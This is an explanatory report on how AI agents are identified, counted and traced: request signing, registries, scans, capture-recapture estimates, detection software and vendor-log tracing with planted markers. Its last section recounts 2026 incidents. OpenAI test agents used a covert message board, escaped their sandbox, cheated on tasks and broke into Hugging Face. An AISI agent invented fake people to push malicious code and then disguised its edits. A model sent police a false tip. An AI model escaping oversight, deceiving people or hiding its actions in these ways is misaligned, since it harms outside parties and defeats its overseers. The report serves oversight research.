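Every request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, the string includes the name ChatGPT-User. The string alone doesn't prove which software sent the request, because any program can send any text. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent requests from a university network under the names of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's bots. A website that counted agents by name would have added those requests to the companies' totals.

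Agents are also often mistaken for people. Six of the 30 products in the index send a string like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses. Some developers do this to get past blocks. Meunier and Major (2026) write in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chrome's engine may also need to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly.

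A company can also publish the ranges of IP addresses from which its agents connect, so that websites can check a visitor's address against the list. This is much harder to fake, since an impostor would need access to a machine in a listed range. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may later pass to another customer, and buying a dedicated range is expensive. Addresses also don't help much with counting agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that agents on a user's computer share the user's address, while some cloud agents spread their visits over dozens of networks.

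In the newest method, the agent signs each request with a private key, much as deployers sign IDs in the 2024 proposals. The request also includes an expiry time and the web address where the deployer publishes the matching public key, so a website can check the signature without a prior arrangement with the deployer. People call the method Web Bot Auth, which is also the name of the IETF working group for which Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are writing the main specification.

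A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to resend it to the same website until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry limit of 24 hours.

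| Method | What a match proves | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nothing | The text of the string |
| Published IP range | The request came from a listed address | A machine in the range |
| Signed request | A holder of the published key signed it | The private key, or a recent signed request to the same site |

### What a signature leaves uncounted

The signature normally identifies a service, not an instance, so an airline that receives 10,000 signed requests from one company's agent cannot tell how many instances sent them or how many users they were for. This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person their own key, because websites could use it to track that person.

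Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a problem websites face as a result, which is that the server deals with an intermediary and can no longer see the users behind it. One response is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user's account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a website can use it to act against a single account behind a shared agent. The airline could also count the codes to get a number of users. This would be closer to the number of agents than a count of requests, but a user with six instances would still appear once.

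There may not be a language model behind the signature. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a script can log in with a person's password, and therefore argues for a separate way to verify that a model is taking part.

Meunier and Major warn that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, an agent whose deployer has not adopted signing, or an agent in disguise. The number of signed requests is therefore a minimum for traffic from the services that sign, and the amount above that minimum is unknown.

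### Who signs, and what honesty costs

ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its requests at the end of 2025. Several large companies have since adopted the method. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon's agent platform, which signs by default, and names Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies that check signatures for websites, but it calls the method "niche on the open web".

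Google published IP address ranges for its Google-Agent in March 2026 and instructions for checking its signatures in May, according to Google's *Changelog*. But Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of the agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change and found that few of the requests were signed.

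Deployers have a reason to hesitate before identifying their agents, because websites often turn declared agents away. Chen and colleagues measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 popular websites. They visited each page with the same software and network, changing only the user-agent string. They also made several visits as Chrome to account for pages that change on their own.

| Name in the user-agent string | Share of sites that refused it but accepted Chrome |
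|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

Websites mostly refused the imitation because it had not proved that it was Anthropic's fetcher. The researchers then used the real fetcher, which connects from a published address, to request 180 of the pages that had refused the imitation. It retrieved 77% of them, and the websites blocked it on only 2%. In most of the remaining cases the fetcher itself declined the request, for instance because the site's published rules for bots excluded it.

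People who run their own agents have no published address range, so websites treat them as impostors when their user-agent string is honest. They can easily avoid many refusals by posing as a browser. When the same software claimed to be Chrome, 61% of the refusals that the declared AI bots met from the university network disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifiable identity is the remedy, since anyone can sign requests without owning a range of addresses. This would help, but a signature from an unknown person shows only that the visitor is the same one as last time, so a website could still refuse everyone its operators don't know.

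Counts of declared agents therefore cover mostly the large deployers, whose agents are the easiest for an overseer to find by other means. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth do not work on browsing agents that choose not to identify themselves. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant, and so need not follow the rules that websites set for bots. Amazon objected that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself, and sued the company.

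### What traffic figures measure

Cloudflare, which sits between visitors and more than 20% of the web, publishes some of the best-known figures. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, based on data from the company's network. It attributes this to agents, but the figure includes all automated traffic, such as search engines and programs that check whether a website is working. In June 2026, 52% of requests from the crawlers that Cloudflare could classify were for AI training, and a crawler that collects training data is not an agent in the sense that matters here.

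The share also depends on what one counts. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also uses Cloudflare's data but puts bots at only 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026. Such differences likely arise because a person's browser requests dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the text, so bots make up a larger share of page views than of all requests.

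HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, separates agents from crawlers. It analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 and found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, roughly an 80-fold increase (Fortune, 2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same study, adds that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total. If agents had made one request in every million the year before, for example, they would now make 80 in every million.

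Agent traffic can rise because there are more agents or because each agent does more, so even a perfect measure of traffic would not show how many agents there are. An overseer could use traffic figures to notice a sudden change, but would need a deployer's records to find out whether more agents had caused it.

Traffic figures also leave out agents that do not visit websites. An agent that edits files on a company's own servers may work for hours without sending a request that Cloudflare or HUMAN Security could record.

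### Moltbook

Moltbook seemed to offer a list of individual agents, which would be a better basis for counting them. It is a social network where AI agents hold the accounts, post, comment and vote. It became famous within days at the end of January 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents.

Security researchers at Wiz looked at Moltbook on 31 January and found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor. Because the site's developer had not set up access rules, anyone with the key could read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database did contain about 1.5 million agent accounts, but that they belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, or one owner for every 88 agents. Wiz read both numbers directly from Moltbook's records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeats Wiz's numbers but does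 not independently confirm them.

Moltbook had more registrations than agents for several reasons. It set no limit on how fast anyone could create accounts, so a short program could register millions. It also did not check that an AI was behind each account, so people could post as "agents" by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". Accounts also stay on the list if their agents stop or never do anything after registering.

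The size of the database supports this reading. Wiz found about 4.75 million records in it, of which 1.5 million were agent accounts. The other 3.25 million or so included posts, comments, votes and private messages, or about two records per registered agent. Some agents were very active, so a large share of the accounts must have done almost nothing.

The average of 88 agents per owner also doesn't show how evenly the accounts were distributed. If a single owner had registered a million accounts, the other 16,999 owners would have had about 29 each. The figure of 17,000 isn't a reliable count of people either, since someone could sign up with several email addresses. The number of agents active on Moltbook may have been closer to the number of owners than to the number of accounts, but we can't tell from those two totals alone.

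Moltbook's one strength as a registry was that its records linked accounts to owners' email addresses, so someone with access could have traced many agents to a person who might answer for them. The security hole undermined this too, because the database included every account's secret token, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Wiz tested the access by editing a live post. An investigator who found a harmful post from that period would know which account it came from, but not whether the account's owner was involved.

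Moltbook's developer fixed the problems within about three hours of Wiz's first message. Without those problems, outsiders might have gone on citing the published total of 1.5 million. A regulator should not have to wait for a leak to learn how many owners are behind a platform's agents. It could require the platform to report that number next to the number of accounts. Limits on registration and a count of accounts active in the past week would also have made Moltbook's total much more useful.

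### Scanning for OpenClaw agents

People who run OpenClaw at home do not have to register anywhere, but some of their agents are visible from outside. OpenClaw has a control panel that the owner opens in a browser. If the panel is reachable from the internet, a scanner can find it by sending requests to many addresses and looking for the panel's characteristic reply. Security companies have long used such scans to find webcams and databases that people left open by mistake.

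A scan of this kind counts exposed control panels, which probably belong to a small and unusual part of all agents. It misses agents on laptops behind a home router, agents whose panel accepts connections only from the same computer, and agents on machines that are switched off at the time. These are the ordinary cases for software that people run on their own computers. The scan is least likely to find agents whose owners are careful or want to keep them secret.

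The scan can also overcount. The same agent appears twice if its home connection gets a new address between two scans, and the scan may count fake panels that researchers set up to study attackers. But it can undercount too, because one panel may control several agents, each with sub-agents. The result is best read as a measure of how many owners have a security problem. It is useful for warning those owners, but it sets no useful upper limit on the number of OpenClaw agents.

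### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists of agents can sometimes be used to estimate how many agents are on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

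The same reasoning works for agents if both lists have identifiers that can be compared. Suppose a bank has a list of 400 agents and a hotel chain has a list of 300, and 60 agents are on both. Of the hotel chain's agents, 60 / 300 = 20% are also on the bank's list. If that share holds for all agents, the bank's 400 are 20% of the total, and the total is 2,000. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of agents on both. Here, N = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different agents (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 are on neither. Chance alone makes the answer uncertain by roughly 400 in either direction.

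The formula assumes that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Agents that hide break this assumption. Suppose there are 5,000 agents, and 3,000 of them pass as human customers at both the bank and the hotel chain. Both lists then include only agents from the other 2,000. The bank still has 400 agents, the hotel chain still has 300 and the overlap is still 60, so the estimate is still 2,000. The overseer could not tell from these lists that 3,000 agents are missing.

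| Situation | True total | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are equally likely to be on each list | 2,000 | 60 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 more agents avoid both lists | 5,000 | 60 | 2,000 |
| New agents replace half of the old ones between the two lists | 2,000 at any moment | 30 | 4,000 |
| The second list is a random sample that includes the hidden agents | 5,000 | 24 | 5,000 |

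The estimate is also too low when agents avoid the lists only some of the time, though by less. It can be too low even if nobody is hiding, when both lists attract the same enthusiasts. Someone who registers an agent on Moltbook may also be more likely to experiment with OpenClaw and leave its control panel open. Comparing Moltbook's accounts with a scan for OpenClaw would then give too large an overlap and too small a total. In practice the two lists could not be matched, because a Moltbook account and an internet address have no identifier in common.

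Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If the bank and the hotel chain receive different identifiers for the same agent, as some privacy proposals recommend, they may recognise only 30 of the 60 agents they share, which doubles the estimate to 4,000. Turnover has the same effect, as the table shows, so the method is unsuitable for sub-agents that finish within a minute. It is better suited to agents that run for weeks, such as a shop's customer service agent or an OpenClaw installation.

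Comparing the bank's and the hotel chain's records with a third list, such as an airline's, can help check the assumptions. If the three pairs of lists give very different totals, at least one assumption is wrong. But the totals could agree perfectly and still leave out agents that avoid all three lists.

A better remedy, as the last row of the table suggests, is to collect one of the lists in a way that agents and their owners cannot influence. An auditor could choose servers at random from a compute provider's data centres and record every agent on them. Hidden agents would be as likely to appear in that sample as any others. With 5,000 agents in total, a random sample of 300 would include about 24 from the bank's list of 400, and the formula would give 400 × 300 / 24 = 5,000. Even if the bank's list were as biased as before, it would not distort the estimate.

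The estimate would cover only agents on that provider's hardware, and the bank's list would have to be limited to the same agents. The auditor would also have to recognise an agent on a server even if the customer had not declared it.

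## Finding unregistered agents and tracing them to their operators

An auditor can recognise an undeclared agent most easily on a computer whose owner allows the search. Employers can search their own laptops, for example with Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program described in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). When someone encounters an agent on the internet, they usually can't search the computer it runs on. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes tracing such agents through the logs of the AI vendor, the company that runs the agent's model.

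### Why an agent looks like ordinary software

Suppose an employee writes a short Python script that prompts Claude for a command, runs it and sends back the result. The script is an agent, but it has no installer or product name, so it does not appear in the company's software inventory. Windows shows only `python.exe`, as it does for other Python programs.

The company could instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that stays connected to an online service while it runs commands, but developers' ordinary tools routinely do this too. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but connect to different services. For example, one copy of a script might contact a language model and the other a public index of software packages. A rule based only on behaviour cannot distinguish them, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about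 its twin.

Agent Detector reports a probable agent when a program is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell, which carries out text commands. Either sign alone is weak evidence, because a chat application connects to an AI service but doesn't act on the computer, and an installer runs commands but doesn't use an AI model.

The detector collects six kinds of evidence. On the same laptop, it found much more for Claude Code than for a home-made Python agent.

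| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the software | Recognisable install path | None |
| Running program | Had started command shells | Had started a command shell |
| Network | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

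Both traces of the home-made agent exist only while it is running.

The detector recognises products and services from a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 service entries, which someone has to keep up to date. The tested version had no entry for OpenClaw, so the detector could find OpenClaw only through general signs such as the connection and the shell.

### What the detector found and missed

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. They ran every test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator, and compared the results with those of three simpler detectors. In the table, an agent counts as found if the detector identified it in at least three of the five runs.

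| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, a common command for installing software packages.

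The score of 12 out of 12 makes Agent Detector look more reliable than it is. The program found two of those agents in only three of the five runs. Earlier versions had flagged one of the ordinary workloads and missed four of the agents, and Canale and Soulis corrected the program after seeing those results. Nine ordinary workloads are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since zero false alarms in nine is consistent with a true rate as high as a third. In a company with 10,000 laptops, even a 1% rate would mean false alarms on 100 of them.

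The tests also favoured the detector because each scan came within seconds of the agent's start, whereas in normal use the detector scans once an hour. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector tells them apart using Windows' temporary record of recently visited domain names. In the experiments these records expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss a home-made agent that has kept the same connection open for an hour. Anthropic avoids this problem by publishing an address range that only its own service uses.

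In another experiment, the detector found an agent that connected intermittently in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments. If the agent behaved this way all day and each hourly scan had the same chance of finding it, the detector would find it within three scans about 76% of the time. A home-made agent that ran only once, for 45 seconds, would have about a 1 in 80 chance of running during an hourly scan.

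The detector missed three further agents used to test its known limits. One had finished before the scan, one ran in a virtual machine on the laptop, and one used a service not in the catalogue. The detector also cannot find agents that run entirely in the cloud.

When the detector does find an agent, attribution is easy because its report includes the computer and the user. Counting agents is harder because the detector produces one finding for each combination of tool and user, so ten copies of Claude Code under one account appear as one finding.

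### From findings to an inventory

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies. Nearly all thought a company needs an inventory before it can explain what its agents do. The inventory should record which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

One interviewee in healthcare gave the example of an employee with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access. The agent runs with its creator's permissions, so the colleague can reach the records through it. To explain a leak, an investigator would need to know that the agent exists, who created it and who else can use it. A detailed log of the agent's decisions would be little help if the investigator didn't know which agent to look up.

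Ten interviews are limited evidence, and Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They also surveyed 370 executives, 76.1% of whom rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. The survey suggests that executives want records in general, but it does not show that companies with inventories handle incidents better.

An inventory also matters for controlling growth, because a company cannot deliberately remove agents it has not found. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved scripts, automations and other tools that agents leave behind. Some of these are agents themselves and can create more. If Xₜ is the total in month t, then

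Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

where δ is the share that the company removes or people abandon each month, φ is the share that are agents, and σ is the number of new tools each of those agents creates. Employees who use agents, Aₜ in number, each add ρ more. When σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

In Canale and Soulis's illustrative example, σφ is 10% a month. If 5% of the tools disappear each month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month. If 15% disappear, the total settles at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any company is above the threshold for continued growth. A company could estimate σ if it recorded which agent created each tool.

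### Tracing an agent through a vendor's logs

Suppose a hotel's website receives thousands of price requests an hour from an agent without an identifier. The agent's internet address may lead only to a hosting company. An AI vendor has the operator's account, but cannot tell which of its many sessions is causing the trouble. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes giving the vendor something to search for:

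1. The hotel reports the problem to an authorised investigator. The investigator lists possible markers, chooses some at random, keeps the choice secret and places them in text that the agent will read. In the simplest case there is only one, such as an invented booking reference in the hotel's reply.
2. The investigator records when the agent read the text, say 14:03, and asks each participating vendor to search its logs from 14:02 to 14:04. The margin allows for delays and differences between clocks.
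3. Each vendor counts how many of the markers appear in the input of every session active in that period.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions with enough matches. It can then warn or suspend the account behind a match, or give the result to the investigator.

The vendor searches only a few minutes of its logs, and other customers' conversations stay on its systems.

An invented booking reference works almost perfectly as a marker if it reaches the model unchanged. But some agents summarise a web page before the model reads it, and a voice agent may mishear a reference number. For these cases the researchers use semantic markers, which are features of meaning, style or structure. On a phone call, for example, the investigator might sound angry and keep returning to one topic. Many callers sound angry, so the vendor looks for a combination of markers.

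The investigator has to be in contact with the agent or predict where it will go next. Prediction is harder, and the May version of the paper left realistic tests of it to future work. Sometimes the investigator may be able to use text the agent has already read. A long passage from a victim's email can serve as a marker if it appears in no other session at the time. The investigator could then trace an agent that has already stopped, as long as the vendor still has the log.

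### How often the wrong session matches

Semantic markers also appear by chance. In tests with simulated conversations, about 360 of the 180,000 unmarked conversations (0.20%) matched by mistake. At the same rate, a vendor with a million active sessions would have to sort through 2,000 mistaken matches.

The rate depends on how many markers the investigator places and how many the vendor must find. Suppose each marker has a probability p of appearing in an unmarked session, independently of the others. If the investigator places k markers and the vendor requires at least m, the probability of a mistaken match is

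P = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = m to j = k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j markers out of k.

If a vendor uses nine markers, each with a 0.5% chance of appearing in an unmarked conversation, and counts a single match as enough, the formula gives a false-match rate of 4.4%, or about 7,900 of 180,000 unmarked conversations. Requiring two matches lowers the rate to 0.088%, or about 160 conversations. Requiring four would remove nearly all false matches but miss more of the marked conversations. In the hardest conversation test, in which the operator tried to suppress the markers, the vendor would have found 92% of marked conversations by requiring two matches and 47% by requiring four.

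Real markers are not fully independent, so the formula can underestimate the rate of mistaken matches. In another experiment, an agent tried to solve hacking challenges on web pages. The detector found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible markers in an unmarked session, so p, the average chance that a given marker appears by accident, was about 22.5%. With seven markers and at least five required to match, the formula predicts a mistaken-match rate of 0.8%. The measured rate was 3.8%, probably because some markers tend to appear together.

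A match is therefore a lead that someone has to check. If the agent is still active, the investigator could repeat the test with new markers. If the two rounds were independent, fewer than one of the 160 mistaken matches in the example would match again, on average.

### How well tracing worked

In the hacking experiment, the researchers recovered every marked session when nobody interfered with the markers. When the operator tried to suppress them, recovery fell to 97% or 84%, depending on how much the operator knew. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing the results. In the May version's test with web pages, they required three matches out of five and found nearly all marked sessions without interference and 82% with it.

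The researchers argue that suppressing markers makes an operator's agent less effective, because the best markers are part of the information the agent needs. One experiment supports this strongly. An agent solved 9% of the hacking challenges when its operator tried to remove reference-number markers, compared with 51% when the operator did not. The evidence for semantic markers is weaker. In one comparison, agents solved 25% of challenges with operator interference and 21% without it, but each figure came from only 28 sessions.

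All of these tests used simulated conversations, public web pages or the researchers' own servers. A trial on a vendor's real logs would show whether its abuse team could handle the number of matches.

Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may not reveal who is responsible. An attacker may have hijacked a harmless agent with instructions on a web page, or the operator may have opened the account under a false name. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the model company's log may identify only the reseller, which would then have to search its own records. *Who Owns This Agent?* recommends that the vendor review and record each request before identifying anyone or taking action.

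### Tracing on request and registering in advance

Tracing could identify the operator of an unregistered agent without requiring the operator to do anything beforehand. Registration identifies the operator faster when the agent has registered and presents its identifier, and it lets an overseer count agents before anything goes wrong.

| | Agent Detector | Tracing on request | Advance registration |
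|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Access to the computer | A cooperating vendor with logs | An operator who registers the agent |
| When it works | When a scan finds evidence | After someone reports an agent | Whenever the agent presents its identifier |
| Where it leads | A user and a computer | A vendor account | The registered owner |
| What it can count | Tools used by each person | Sessions of an account already found | Registered agents |

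Tracing does not reduce the time before someone first notices harm. After that, the victim has to report the agent, the investigator has to reach it, and the vendor has to review the request. Once the vendor finds the account, it could check for other sessions doing the same thing, so a complaint about one scam conversation might lead it to hundreds more. Operators who spread their agents over several accounts or vendors would be harder to investigate.

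Tracing also avoids one of the main privacy drawbacks of identifiers, since ordinary users do not have to disclose anything in advance. However, the vendor has to keep a searchable record of sessions, nearly all of them unrelated to any complaint. Searching for semantic markers requires the text itself or stored data from inside the model.

Retention periods limit what an investigator can trace. If a vendor has agreed not to store a customer's data, the investigator could not trace that customer unless the vendor kept a short-lived record for this purpose. Keeping records for a few days would be enough to trace agents that people report quickly, with less risk to privacy than storing everything for a year. An investigator could also ask the vendor to preserve the relevant few minutes of records while a court considers the request for access.

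On work computers, the privacy concern is monitoring by the employer. Agent Detector does not read prompts or the contents of files, and it shows employees a notice when it finds an unapproved agent, whereas Microsoft's comparable tool does not notify them. But even limited hourly reports add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing such monitoring. Canale and Soulis also point out that clicking to acknowledge the notice does not count as consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse.

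### When the model runs on a stranger's computer

Both methods fail if the operator downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on their own computer. The hotel has no right to scan that computer. It can still place a marker in the agent's path, but no vendor receives the text, so there is no log to search. If a vendor hosts the open-weight model instead, the vendor can log its sessions as it would for any other model.

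An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. The agent may run on private hardware or use a vendor that did not take part. The vendor may also have had the session but failed to find it because the markers did not reach the model intact.

Many operators use vendors, including some who could probably manage without them. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets. The attackers controlled their own infrastructure, but their requests to the model still went through Anthropic. Tracing agents through vendors would reach fewer such groups if downloadable models became good enough for the same work.

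For a self-hosted agent, investigators have to rely on the traces it leaves elsewhere. A hotel the agent contacted online, for example, has its internet address and perhaps an email address, a phone number or a payment. If the operator rents a server, the hosting company may have the operator's name and billing records. If the agent runs at home, the police may be able to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. The style of the agent's messages may suggest which model it uses, but thousands of people may have downloaded the same model.

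If these records lead to a computer that the police can lawfully seize, the police can search it for model files, settings and signs of recent use, much as Agent Detector does. But the computer's owner may not be the operator. If the agent is running there without the owner's knowledge, the owner is another victim, and the police have to resume the search for the operator using whatever the computer recorded about how the agent arrived.

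## Agents that left their test environments in 2026 and how they were noticed

In July 2026, agents under test at three organisations acted on other people's systems without being asked to. OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions on the internet, and one of them invented fake people to push malicious code into a public software project. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic did not notice the tip for ten weeks.

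Each organisation had started the agents itself and kept logs of their work, but did not watch them. Hugging Face and the police did not know the agents and had no identifier for them.

### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and had no authorised way to contact the others. But the agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used that server as a message board.

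Agents began leaving notes on the server during training runs. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
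- On 27 June a security tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July responders investigated the server after heavy agent traffic had brought it down. They found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one.

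The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### From the test to Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Later that day they made a new message board out of folder names. Many had tasks that no model had solved, and they worked together on ways to cheat. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, using login credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its software.

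| July 2026 | What happened | What each company knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Neither company notices |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face knows of the attack but not who is behind it |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It still does not know which model the attacker used |
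| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to the ExploitGym tests | OpenAI knows that its agents have attacked its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies know |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public knows |

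A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security data picked out the signals that revealed the agents' attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". The company had cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, so it must have noticed them by then.

The alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

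OpenAI linked the two incidents by comparing records with Hugging Face. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

### Conflicting dates and the 17,600 actions

Published accounts give different starting dates for the incident, mostly because they describe different events. Agents first wrote an unauthorised file to the package server on 20 April, left the first message on 12 May and first reached the internet through the server on 26 May. The July episode began when agents regained internet access on 8 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives 02:28 UTC on 9 July, the time of the first action that Hugging Face recovered.

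Dubach puts the agents' first command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's earliest confirmed command on what appears to be the same machine came at 08:30. Hugging Face may have recovered an earlier command than OpenAI did. The difference is too small to affect comparisons of delays measured in days.

Hugging Face published its own timeline in late July, about a month before OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted on 28 July that OpenAI had yet to give more details of how its agents got out. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

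| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for two to three of those days. The first two days, before the agents entered those systems, account for 28% of the actions.

Only OpenAI had the records needed to count the agents that took part. Hugging Face could tell that the attack came from many short-lived sandboxes, but it could not work out the number of agents from the actions or the clusters, because one fast agent can take as many actions as dozens of slow ones.

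### Where the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents come from

OpenAI's technical report does not give the number of agents involved. The commonly cited figures, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information.

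OpenAI gave the researchers the contents of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one instance's reasoning and actions. A search for mentions of the board had produced 1,196 of these transcripts, which is close to METR's figure for the number of agents on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share found the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

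To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An overseer can use the same method whenever agents leave two kinds of record. The method would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere, and METR found that some agents had exchanged files through outside services.

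The figures cover only part of the episode. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date but says nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The count of 1,200 agents therefore excludes those that used message boards only in May or June and those that first appeared in the attack on OpenAI's own computers on 19 July.

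Outsiders learned about the message board even later than about the attack. According to Fortune, OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference.

### The AI Security Institute's hacking challenge

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its *Incident Report* internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. It also switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse for hacking. It did both to measure the most the models could do. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

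In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

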